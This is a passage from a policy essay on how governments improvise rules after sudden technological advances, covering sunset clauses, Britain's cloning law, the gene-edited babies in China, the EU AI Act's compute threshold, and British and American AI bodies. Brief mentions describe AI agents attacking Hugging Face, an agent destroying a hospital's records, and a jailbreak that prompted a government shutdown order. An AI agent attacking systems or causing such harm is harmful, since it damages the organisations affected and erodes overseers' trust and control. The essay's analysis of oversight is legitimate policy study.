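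The two disagree about how often crisis laws are wrong and how many good laws would survive a review. A simple calculation with made-up figures shows how much each matters. Suppose a good rule brings society €10 million a year and a bad one costs it €12 million a year. A permanent rule lasts ten years, whether good or bad. A temporary rule lasts two years, after which officials always drop it if it is bad but may fail to renew it if it is good.

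| Expected benefit over ten years | 60 percent chance the rule is good | 90 percent chance the rule is good |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule | €12 million | €78 million |
| Temporary, every good rule renewed | €50.4 million | €87.6 million |
| Temporary, half of good rules lost | €26.4 million | €51.6 million |

An end date is worth including when officials are unsure whether a rule is good, even if lobbyists get half of the good rules dropped. It isn't worth that loss when officials are already fairly sure the rule is good. The example favours Romano's argument in one respect, because it assumes that reviewers always recognise a bad rule.

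Romano's description of how crisis rules begin fits all three cases. The SEC approved its pauses before the inquiry ended, China's first draft demanded something no developer could deliver, and Congress passed its rider without waiting for the advice the FDA had requested. The cases give less support to her remedy, a sunset clause combined with a review. The exchanges corrected the trading pauses because mistaken trades and the events of 24 August 2015 had exposed faults, and they could have done so under a permanent rule. China softened its rules through consultation, before they took effect. The embryo rider has a sunset clause but no review, so it is a poor test of her full proposal, though it is a good reason not to adopt a sunset clause without a review.

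Coffee's fear did not come true in these cases either, but they are a poor test of it. The exchanges and trading firms liked the pauses, which protected them from bad trades. All three comment letters on the proposal to make limit up–limit down permanent supported it. The scientists and patients who dislike the embryo rider have far less influence than banks. China's companies did get weaker rules as officials had time to reconsider, but some of the original rules were unworkable.

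Coffee has better evidence in the Dodd-Frank Act itself, which required banks to move some of their riskier swaps trading out of the units that hold insured deposits. In December 2014 Congress repealed most of that requirement through a provision in a must-pass spending bill, using language based largely on a draft by Citigroup's lobbyists. The repeal supports his account of fading attention but weakens his case against expiry, because the requirement had no sunset clause and the banks still got most of it repealed. Must-pass spending bills also helped the embryo rider's supporters keep their rule.

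### Whether temporary laws teach anything

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen made a different argument for temporary laws in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). A legislature can pass a law now and decide again later, using what it has learned. It also keeps more control over the agency that carries out the law, because the agency will need its support at renewal. Gersen thought temporary laws could suit newly recognised risks especially well, since legislators know little about them and may overreact. He took seriously the objection that repeated renewals give lobbyists more chances to seek favours, but pointed out that lobbyists can seek them over permanent laws too.

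The trading pauses are close to what Gersen had in mind. Exchanges record every trade, the SEC required them to supply data on the pilot, and its own economists could examine the results. The first expiry date, in December 2010, would still have been far too early. Six months was long enough to find false alarms, which were common, but not to learn how the pauses worked in a market-wide panic, which was rare. The lower thresholds for whole-market halts began as a pilot in 2013, and prices did not fall far enough to trigger them until March 2020, when trading stopped four times. The SEC made them permanent two years later. A temporary rule against rare disasters may need to last for years before officials know whether it works.

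As with a pause, officials learn more from a rule that leaves out some companies or products. From 2016 to 2018, the SEC required wider steps between the prices that traders could quote for about 1,200 smaller stocks, hoping to encourage trading, and kept a similar group under the old rules. The wider steps generally made trading more expensive for investors, and the SEC let the pilot expire. The SEC had planned that experiment, but officials responding to an emergency may not feel able to leave half the market unprotected. The SEC created a similar comparison by accident when it started the 2010 pauses with only the largest companies.

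Bans produce much less information. Because the FDA cannot consider any trial of embryo editing or mitochondrial donation, American officials learn about their safety only from laboratory work and from other countries. They learned more about mitochondrial donation from the British births than from ten years of the rider. China's rules fall somewhere in between. Regulators there see the test results of every company that applies for approval, but outsiders cannot use most of that information to judge whether the rules are too strict or too weak.

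The SEC's 2019 decision is a compromise between Romano's and Coffee's positions. Limit up–limit down no longer expires, so opponents cannot end it by blocking a renewal, but the exchanges must keep publishing evidence about how it performs. One weakness, which fund managers raised at the time, is that the exchanges run the plan and write the reports, while the funds and brokers who trade under it have only an advisory role. An agency that copies the arrangement for a new technology could give the review to someone who did not write the rule, and bind itself to respond to the findings by a fixed date.

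## Passing new laws and creating new bodies in a hurry

A temporary rule helps only if some agency already has power over the subject. If none does, or if the agency lacks people who understand the technology, a government can pass a statute or set up a new body. Both usually take longer than the other responses, because legislators have to agree on a text and a new body has to hire staff. But a statute can create crimes and duties that officials could not impose on their own, and a new body can use what it learns from one surprise to handle the next.

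Haste causes different problems for new laws and new bodies. People who draft a statute in a few weeks describe the technology as it looks at the time, and judges and companies then have to apply that description for years. A new body can change its approach more easily, but a leader who creates one by announcement can give it only the money and powers the government already has.

### Britain's 19-day cloning ban

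Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 made it a crime to create or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. It defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete". In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned by replacing the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of an adult cell. This method uses no sperm, so fertilisation never takes place.

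The ProLife Alliance, a group opposed to embryo research, asked the High Court to declare that the Act did not cover embryos made this way. On 15 November 2001 the judge agreed, so Britain apparently had no law against cloning a person. Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor who had announced plans to clone a baby, expressed interest in working there.

The government introduced a bill six days after the ruling. The House of Lords passed it on 26 November and the House of Commons on 29 November, and it became law on 4 December. The Human Reproductive Cloning Act created a single offence, placing in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation", punishable by up to ten years in prison.

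Parliament could move this fast because ministers had already promised a ban earlier in the year and hardly any members wanted to defend cloning babies. But members disagreed about cloning embryos for research, so the government left research out of the bill. Until the courts ruled again, a laboratory could apparently make cloned embryos for research without anyone's permission.

Meanwhile the government appealed, and the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in January 2002. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, unanimously upheld that decision in March 2003. Lord Bingham, the senior judge, reasoned that Parliament had meant to regulate all live human embryos outside the body, and had mentioned fertilisation only because nobody in 1990 knew another way to make one. He added that a law about dogs could not apply to cats, but it could apply to an animal that people began to regard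 as a dog only after the law passed.

The 1990 Act had therefore covered cloned embryos from the start. The emergency law still mattered because unlicensed use of an embryo carried only two years in prison under the old Act, and the regulator could in theory have licensed the cloning of a baby. Ministers also could not have known in November 2001 that they would win the appeal. The law was mainly a precaution, and it had few drawbacks.

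In 2008 Parliament replaced the ban with a better-designed law. The new law describes the embryos that a clinic may place in a woman and prohibits all others, rather than naming a forbidden technique, so a new technique is illegal until Parliament allows it. The law also lets ministers make an exception for mitochondrial donation through regulations, which both houses must approve. Parliament approved such regulations in 2015, while the American budget rider still blocks trials of the same treatment.

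### How China learned of the gene-edited babies

In 2003, long before anyone tried editing embryos for pregnancy, China's health ministry issued standards that prohibited fertility clinics from altering the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos used for reproduction. But the standards carried no criminal penalty, and they were aimed at licensed clinics rather than at a university scientist working in secret.

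He Jiankui was a biophysicist on unpaid leave from the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to disable the CCR5 gene in their embryos. HIV uses the protein made by this gene to enter cells. The children gained little from the risk, since clinics can already wash sperm to keep a father's HIV from reaching an embryo.

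Officials learned of the trial from journalists. On 25 November 2018 *MIT Technology Review* reported on it after finding it in a public registry, where the scientist had entered it only that month. Within hours the Associated Press reported that twin girls had been born, and the scientist posted videos announcing the births. The next day the National Health Commission ordered Guangdong province to investigate. Three days later the science ministry ordered a halt to his work.

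Several American scientists had known about the project for months. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, had objected to it in a private email. None of them alerted the Chinese authorities in time, and it was unclear whom a foreign researcher should have told.

In preliminary findings in January 2019, the provincial investigators concluded that the scientist had deliberately avoided oversight, forged an ethics approval and arranged for other people to take blood tests in place of the HIV-positive volunteers, who could not legally receive fertility treatment. The university dismissed him.

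Prosecutors then had to find a crime that fit, and they charged him and two colleagues with practising medicine without a licence, an offence written with unqualified doctors in mind. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. His colleagues received shorter sentences, one of which was suspended. The court also confirmed that a third edited child had been born. The charge fit better than the "export" theory behind the order against Fable 5, since none of the three had a licence and they had plainly organised a medical procedure. But it would not have worked against a licensed fertility doctor who did the same.

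### What China changed

Chinese legislators were already drafting the country's first civil code, and they added an article on genes and embryos. Article 1009 requires medical and scientific work in this area to follow state rules and not to endanger health, offend ethics or harm the public interest. The wording is too general for a scientist to work out what is forbidden, but it provides a legal basis for more detailed rules.

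The amended Criminal Law is more precise, and licensed doctors can now be prosecuted too. Anyone who implants a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal can go to prison for up to three years if the circumstances are serious, or for three to seven years if they are especially serious.

The National Health Commission had also published a draft regulation on new biomedical techniques in February 2019, three months after the announcement. The State Council, China's cabinet, did not issue the final version until autumn 2025. Under these rules, only leading hospitals may run clinical studies of such techniques. Each study must pass scientific and ethical reviews and be on file with the health authorities. A technique needs separate approval before it enters ordinary care.

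| Step | Date | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Provincial investigators give their findings | January 2019 | 2 months |
| Court sentences He Jiankui | December 2019 | 13 months |
| Legislature adopts the Civil Code | May 2020 | 18 months |
| Legislature amends the Criminal Law | December 2020 | 25 months |
| State Council rules take effect | May 2026 | 7 years, 5 months |

The ban came much sooner than the system for supervising permitted research, probably because it was easier to write. Nearly everyone agreed that nobody should implant an edited embryo yet. To set up the supervision system, the State Council had to decide which hospitals could test hundreds of other treatments, and a mistake could have held back a large industry.

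The criminal article does not define "serious" circumstances. It refers to edited embryos, so a court would have to decide whether it also covers embryos made from edited eggs or sperm. Chinese criminal law applies to citizens abroad, but prosecutors may decline to pursue an offence with a maximum sentence of three years or less, including the basic version of this one. A scientist could therefore take the work to a more permissive country at modest legal risk.

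Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent, argued in 2023 that China's ethics-review rules focused on hospitals, universities and research institutes and did too little about private ventures. The State Council rules narrow this gap, because a company that pays for a clinical study must now run it through an approved hospital. They do less to stop someone willing to forge the paperwork, as He Jiankui was.

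### The World Health Organization's committee

The World Health Organization (WHO) announced an expert committee on human genome editing in December 2018, and its 18 members first met in March 2019. They quickly agreed that it would be irresponsible for anyone to proceed with pregnancies from edited embryos and called for a public registry of research. That June a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said he wanted to implant edited embryos too. WHO's director-general responded in July by asking regulators everywhere not to allow such work until its implications had been properly considered, and Russian health officials later took the same position.

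WHO cannot forbid an experiment, so its committee could act only through national governments and scientists who cared about their reputations. The committee's final reports, in July 2021, recommended a way for people to report illegal or unsafe research confidentially, which was a sensible answer to the problem Mello and others had faced. The registry is a weaker safeguard, because a scientist who hides a project from the authorities is unlikely to register it, or may register it only after the babies are born.

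### A chapter the EU had not planned

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use. Software for choosing job applicants, for example, counted as high-risk and had to meet strict requirements, while a spam filter faced almost none. A general-purpose model can do either job and thousands of others, so it has no single intended use, and the draft had no obvious place for it.

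EU governments had begun to discuss the problem before ChatGPT. In December 2022, a week after its release, they adopted a position that mentioned general-purpose AI but left most of the details for the Commission to settle later. The European Parliament proposed duties for all general-purpose models in June 2023. France and Germany each had a promising young AI company to protect, and in November, weeks before negotiations were due to end, they and Italy objected to binding rules for models and suggested codes of conduct instead.

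Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December after more than 36 hours of talks. The new chapter requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from some of these requirements. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

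The Act still shows signs of haste. Its definition of a serious incident comes from the part of the draft about AI systems with particular uses, and the negotiators relied on it for models as well. The Commission's 2021 version included events that might have led to serious harm, but the final text covers only those that did. As a result, OpenAI may not have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

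### Why the line is at 10^25 operations

The negotiators settled on computing power as the way to decide which models pose systemic risk. Ideally they would have measured dangerous abilities, but there was no agreed test, and a company can test a model only after training it. A model falls under the stricter duties if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). A company can estimate this number before training begins, and more computing generally produces a more capable model.

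The Commission said the threshold of 10^25 operations was meant to cover the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. It therefore reflected what counted as the frontier in late 2023. Nobody had found that models became dangerous at that level, and President Biden's order of October 2023 had set a reporting threshold ten times higher.

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable value inside the model) for each token in the training data. This estimate leads to different legal results for two open models from 2024.

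| Model | Parameters used for each token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |

DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat the Llama model on many published benchmarks with less than a tenth of the computing, because it uses only a small part of its network for each token. A threshold based on computing will miss more models like this as developers become more efficient. Such a threshold also covers more models each year that are no longer near the frontier. The research group Epoch AI counted over 30 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025.

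The Act partly makes up for this. A company above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without reopening the whole Act, subject to objection from Parliament or the member states. In 1990, the British Parliament provided no comparable way to update its definition of an embryo, so judges had to do it.

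### The chapter in late 2026

The Act left much of the practical detail to a code of practice. Independent experts wrote the code with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and three weeks before the duties took effect. Most leading Western developers signed, though xAI accepted only the part on safety and security and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act but has to show another way that it complies.

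The Commission gained the power to enforce the chapter on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

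The AI Office's investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack is an early test of these powers. The attack happened in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The Commission also has to work with an unclear definition. Even so, it can demand answers from OpenAI, something American federal officials mostly cannot do.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards were not ready. It did not propose changing the enforcement dates for the model chapter. The high-risk rules, which officials had planned for years, were running later than the model chapter, which negotiators had added near the end. One reason is that the model chapter applies to a few companies under one central enforcer, while the high-risk rules affect thousands of companies and depend on authorities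 in 27 countries.

### Britain's AI taskforce

A government can create a body much faster than the EU wrote its chapter if the body needs no legal powers. In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on large AI models, based on the group that had bought the country's COVID-19 vaccines. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had recently published an essay warning about the race to build more powerful AI. He led the taskforce and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

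That September, Hogarth wrote that the department had employed one full-time researcher in frontier AI when he arrived. He concentrated on hiring and offered technical staff much more than ordinary civil-service pay. In his first 11 weeks he recruited an advisory board that included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. He also hired the first researchers and signed up outside organisations to help build tests. The taskforce showed early work on AI risks to ministers and executives at the Bletchley Park summit in November, where Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute.

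The institute's budget is now about £66 million a year. But it has no statute of its own, so it cannot demand access to a model, make a company fix one or stop a release. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, then repeatedly put off the bill.

The lack of legal power mattered most in the beginning. In June 2023 Sunak said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised early or priority access to their models. Ten months later *Politico* reported that most of the big developers had still not let the institute test models before release. Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the launch in June 2024. By then the institute had more than 30 technical staff and had published its first test results and testing software. Companies had a reason to cooperate because the institute had the expertise to give them useful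 findings, which a new body could not have done. Two years later this work let it compare Mythos Preview with older models within days.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The American task force has far more senior members and much less time. President Trump established it on 29 September 2026 and announced it on 4 October without saying what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice-chairs are Emil Michael of the Defense Department, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, who leads the Federal Trade Commission. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

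The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to finish its work (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), so it should finish around 12 February 2027. It asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biological risks and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and on keeping models under control. Stan adds that Clayton and the national cyber director run a group on the September accord with AI companies.

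Kupor defended the lack of new legislation in an interview for Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026). He said the worst course would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and write rules that then had unintended effects. The British embryo law and the EU's threshold both support his worry that legal wording becomes outdated. But they also show ways to manage the problem, since Parliament later replaced its short ban and the Commission can change the threshold.

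Curi also describes rival camps among the officials responsible for AI. Bessent and the White House chief of staff have quietly encouraged some oversight, while Michael and the presidential adviser David Sacks are wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. A body whose members disagree can settle a dispute that would otherwise hold up the whole government, or it can avoid the dispute by recommending only what no member opposes.

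The Force has no legal power over companies, though some of its members do. Ferguson's commission, for example, can sue over unfair or deceptive business practices. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that in October the administration presented legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. A month later the Force advised agencies to limit the liability of companies that report incidents, which Emergent calls a reversal. The two positions could be consistent if agencies protected a company for reporting promptly but still punished it for careless safeguards. The Force has not publicly explained how agencies would separate the two.

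The task force produced its most concrete result so far on 3 December, when it met SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying out the accord. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then the companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance, in wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

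These dates improve on the September accord, which had none. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published commitments also set no common standard for the controls, so six companies could meet the January deadline with very different rules.

Kupor and other officials think that audits and reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law. A company that tells investors its models are under control may indeed face a lawsuit if its auditor says otherwise. But securities law mainly protects investors from misleading statements, so it does little for a hospital that loses its records to an AI agent if the company had disclosed the risk.

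The Force lacks the power to solve some problems. It wants operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks carried out with AI, but Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, notes that the law underlying the sharing of cyber-threat information was due to expire in December, and only Congress can renew it. On 17 November, a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) asked the Force to bring together AI developers, security companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find and repair software flaws. The Force is better suited to this task, which requires senior officials who can convene these groups and agencies that can do the technical work afterwards.

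### What each body could do in six months

By mid-December 2023, six months after his appointment, Hogarth had a research team, access to powerful computers and a permanent institute, but no published results yet from testing a company's model. The £100 million let him start hiring at once, and the summit gave companies and ministers a date to prepare for. Test results took longer because his staff first had to design the tests, and companies could withhold their models.

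In the little over two months it has existed, the Super Intelligence Force has issued its incident-reporting notice, advised agencies on liability and obtained dates from six companies. It could do this quickly because its members already run large parts of the government and the companies need good relations with them. But those members have other full-time jobs, and the Force depends on existing agencies, including the small office formerly called CAISI, to examine models.

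| | UK taskforce, from June 2023 | US Super Intelligence Force, from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | A technology investor from outside government | The director of national intelligence |
| Technical work | Its own researchers | Existing agencies and science advisers |
| Legal power over AI companies | None | None of its own |
| Early results | Staff, partners and demonstrations | Notices, advice and agreed deadlines |
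| Planned life | Became permanent within five months | 120 days to complete its main task |

By the end of March 2027, the Force could have delivered its recommendations and seen whether the companies met their first deadlines, but it is less likely to know whether the companies' controls work. Its recommendations are due less than two weeks after the companies' internal standards, and an auditor hired at the end of December would have had about six weeks to examine very complex software. Clayton's group could ask each auditor for an interim report in early February, or the Force could tell the president which conclusions have to wait for the full audits.

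## Which features of institutions made the response better or worse

It is too early to compare the results of the Super Intelligence Force with those of the British taskforce. Older responses to new technologies and other surprises give a better idea of which features of an institution help when officials have to improvise.

The table rates ten responses on six features. The last column applies the four tests of harm averted, burdens, legality and ease of correction. The ratings are rough, and a reasonable person could move several by a step.

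| Response | Standing authority | In-house expertise | Access to facts | Written reasons | End date or review | Coordination among agencies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-research pause, 1974 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Good: safeguards within two years, later relaxed |
| Swap-dealer meeting, 2005 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Good, on a narrow problem |
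| Short-selling ban, 2008 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | End date only | Partly | Poor: harder trading, little or no support for prices |
| Trading pauses, 2010 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Good, after corrections |
| Virus-research pause, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Review, no date | Partly | Mixed: three years' delay, dispute unsettled |
| Drone registration, 2015 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Mixed: unlawful, but cheap and soon put right |
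| Embryo-editing rider, 2015 | Yes | No | No | No | End date only | No | Poor: also blocks a treatment that Britain allows |
| ChatGPT halt, 2023 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Mixed: quick changes, main legal question open |
| China's interim AI rules, 2023 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Mixed: unworkable demands dropped, censorship kept |
| Order against Fable 5, 2026 | Disputed | Little used | Partly | No | No | No | Poor on the public evidence: wide shutdown, doubtful legality |

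### The patterns and their exceptions

Coordination separates the good responses from the rest better than any other column. All three good responses had it, and among the others only China's interim rules did. Coordination mattered in the two financial cases because pausing a share on one exchange does little if another keeps trading it, and because no single supervisor could give orders to all 14 swap dealers. Italy's privacy regulator was the exception. It acted alone and got changes from OpenAI within a month because it had enough power over ChatGPT in Italy to manage without help.

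Officials had good data in both of the financial cases where the response went well. The biologists in 1974 responded well without good data, perhaps because they had planned a meeting to deal with what they did not know.

The regulators behind all three good responses also had in-house experts, but so did those behind the short-selling ban and the drone rule, so having experts is evidently not enough. The Commerce Department had a testing office when it issued the order against Fable 5, but the office's work had little influence on the decision.

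Every good response also included written reasons, as did some of the others. These help a company work out how to comply. The Italian regulator listed its objections to ChatGPT and then nine conditions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited a law but did not explain why the limits were necessary, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026), which describes a copy obtained by Bloomberg. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Anthropic complained it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Just Security pointed out at the time that Commerce could have ended the speculation about its motives by publishing the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it and how likely other models were to have the same weakness.

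Even if the evidence had been written down, the two sides would have had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic promised only after the order to work on one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Each good response set a deadline for reviewing its results. An expiry date without a review achieved much less. For example, the embryo-editing rider expires every year, and Congress renews it each time without a review. China's rules had neither kind of date, but regulators had already removed the worst demands during a public consultation.

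Existing legal authority was the least reliable predictor of a good response. Berg and his colleagues responded well in 1974 without any, while the SEC had plenty in 2008 and responded badly. Authority did matter for the drone rule, which a court struck down because the agency lacked the power to issue it. But officials with the authority to act can still act on a mistaken theory.

The short-selling ban is the most awkward case in the table. The SEC had the power and staff to impose it and published an order with an end date, but the ban failed because short selling was not the main reason bank shares were falling. Most of these features help a response survive in court or make it easier to undo, but they are much less help in making sure officials have found the right cause.

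### What product teams show about improvising

Moorman and Miner collected some of the best quantitative evidence on when improvisation works, though they studied companies rather than governments. They followed two product-development teams for nine months, one at an electronic instrument maker and one at a food manufacturer. Investigators attended and recorded 25 to 30 meetings at each company and picked two of the team's actions at random from each meeting, which gave them 107 actions, such as changing a part or choosing a distributor.

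Within a week of each action, the team leader rated how much the team had improvised. The leader also rated the team's "organisational memory" for that kind of action, meaning its established procedures, knowledge and skills. About four weeks later, the same leader rated the results.

Although both companies had formal planning procedures, their teams improvised. The average improvisation rating was 4.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. Teams improvised much less when they had a lot of relevant memory, probably because they already had a routine to follow.

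Memory also changed how improvisation turned out. Moorman and Miner split the actions into those with low and high memory and measured how closely improvisation was associated with each result. A negative coefficient means that more improvisation was associated with worse results. For saving time, the coefficient was −0.18 when memory was low and +0.17 when it was high. For cost, it rose from −0.18 to +0.09. For teamwork, it rose from −0.41 to −0.23 but stayed negative.

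Memory made no significant difference to how well an improvised product suited its customers. Moorman and Miner think this is because their questions measured what the team knew about its own work, not what it knew about customers' wants. The same explanation fits some of the regulators. In 2010 the SEC's staff were writing a rule about how exchanges match orders, a subject they had years of experience with. The export-control bureau knew a great deal about chips and the companies that buy them, but that helped less in June 2026, when officials had to predict what an AI company could do if it had to shut out foreigners by nightfall.

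Sharing information within the team just before acting also helped. Improvisation was associated with much worse product design when team members shared little (−0.57), but the association almost disappeared when they shared a lot (−0.01). This supports the view that coordination and access to facts matter. When conditions around the team were changing rapidly, improvisation was associated with better design but also with higher costs.

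These are small effects from two companies, and the same few people rated both the actions and the results. Unlike a regulator, a product team also has no opponents who will take it to court. Still, the finding on memory is a useful warning. An agency with strong routines will improvise better when it has to, but it may be slow to notice the need. In their theoretical paper of the same year, Moorman and Miner expect memory for skills to affect mainly the speed of improvisation, and memory for facts to affect its novelty. An agency that is stronger on skills than on facts may therefore act quickly but have few new ideas.

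### An emergency centre without its building

New York lost its emergency operations centre on 11 September 2001. The centre was on the 23rd floor of 7 World Trade Center. Staff evacuated that morning, and the building collapsed in the afternoon. Officials worked from temporary quarters, including the police academy, and then moved to Pier 92, a passenger-ship terminal on the Hudson River, where they had a larger centre running within about three days.

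James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, then at the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center, went to New York soon after the attacks and watched the new centre at work. In *Elements of Resilience After the World Trade Center Disaster* (2003), they argue that the city could rebuild the centre quickly because the organisation had survived the loss of its rooms and equipment. Its staff knew one another from earlier emergencies and drills, and knew what each agency did and what desks, maps and telephone lines they needed. They copied much of the old arrangement and changed it as new needs appeared.

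The city had planned a bioterrorism exercise at Pier 92 for 12 September, so officials already had the site in mind and supplies on hand. The timing was lucky, but it helped only because the city held exercises.

In later work on improvisation in disasters, Wachtendorf and Kendra distinguish between reproducing something that was lost, adapting something that exists, and creating something that has no model. The new centre was largely a reproduction. The boat evacuation of lower Manhattan on the same day was closer to creation, since ferries, tugs and private boats carried hundreds of thousands of people off the island without a plan.

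A regulator facing a capability jump can rarely reproduce a lost rule, because no earlier rule existed. It usually has to adapt an existing idea, as the SEC did when it extended trading halts from whole markets to single shares. New York's emergency managers had it easier in one respect, because nobody disputed that there was an emergency. In June 2026 Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether there was one, and good working relations between agencies would not have settled that disagreement.

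### When a crisis changes the rules

Officials could also learn from one surprise and be better prepared for the next. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) collects ten case studies of how governments in industrialised democracies changed their rules after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses ranged from tighter standards and stronger incentives to cosmetic changes that hid inaction.

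Some institutional features helped the American response to the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and others hurt it. The drilling rig caught fire in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's royalties, so critics said it had an interest in letting them drill. A month into the spill, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency split into three.

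In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan finds that splitting the agency changed little about how people worked. The royalty collectors were already a separate group, based in Colorado. The two new offshore bureaus, one for leasing and one for safety, continued to share an office in New Orleans and a computer system. A task force identified 49 ways the bureaus depended on each other and tried to preserve those links. Before the spill, reformers in Congress had mostly wanted to combine functions, because the agency was bad at collecting money.

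Public attention did not last long either. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in March 2010 and more than 200 in May, but by August the number was approaching its usual level. In March 2011, more Americans put economic growth ahead of the environment than had just before the explosion.

Carrigan concludes from this that a symbolic reform can be useful, because it meets the demand for action without committing the country to a policy that people will not want a year later. That is a fair point about the reorganisation, which left older plans for reform open. But such a reform can also persuade the public that officials have fixed a problem when they have not, as Carrigan acknowledges, and then the pressure to fix it disappears.

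The agency had begun work on its more substantial changes well before the spill. In October 2010 it required offshore operators to have a formal system for finding and controlling hazards. Its staff had worked on the idea with the oil industry since the early 1990s and had begun drafting a rule in 2006, so the agency already had the content when the spill prompted it to act. Romano's complaint that crisis laws often reuse existing proposals is less worrying when the proposal was written for the problem at hand.

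A safety directive the agency wrote in June 2010 did worse. A judge declared it unlawful that October because the agency had skipped public notice and comment. By then the agency had put many of the same requirements into an interim final rule, so the judge's decision had little effect on drilling.

*Policy Shock* recommends standing agencies of expert investigators, who would identify the causes of a crisis and propose changes. Its chapter *Institutional Mechanisms for Investigating the Regulatory Implications of a Major Crisis* covers two forms of investigation, the commission of inquiry and the safety board. The Society Pages describes how the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 led NASA to inspect heat shields much more closely and reduce the danger from falling foam. But it treats this outcome as the least typical of five patterns after disasters.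 In another of the five, officials are slow to act on a useful report.

Many researchers doubt that inquiries find the right lessons. Stark (2019) describes scholars who see them as ceremonies to restore faith in the existing order, or as a way of manufacturing history. These doubts seem better founded for some crises than for others. Engineers could test whether foam would damage a shuttle wing by firing foam at one, but nobody could rerun the financial crisis, and the Republican appointees on the commission that investigated it dissented from its report. A capability jump in AI falls between these cases because investigators can repeat a test on the same model but cannot easily determine how attackers would have used it.

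### Whether the executive has to act first

Some of the features in the table take time, and the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that anyone can force a government to take that time in a serious crisis. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they argue that legislators cannot foresee a crisis well enough to write rules for it and lack the information and speed to manage one, so they hand broad powers to the executive, sometimes after a show of reluctance. For example, the House of Representatives voted down the bank rescue on 29 September 2008, and Congress passed a $700 billion version four days later. Judges get involved even later and tend to defer to officials, because they know less than the officials do and do not want the blame if something goes wrong.

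Posner and Vermeule do not think this leads to tyranny, because they think politics restrains the executive more than law does. A president still needs support from voters and other politicians, and has reasons to seem trustworthy, for instance by appointing people from the other party or voluntarily accepting limits.

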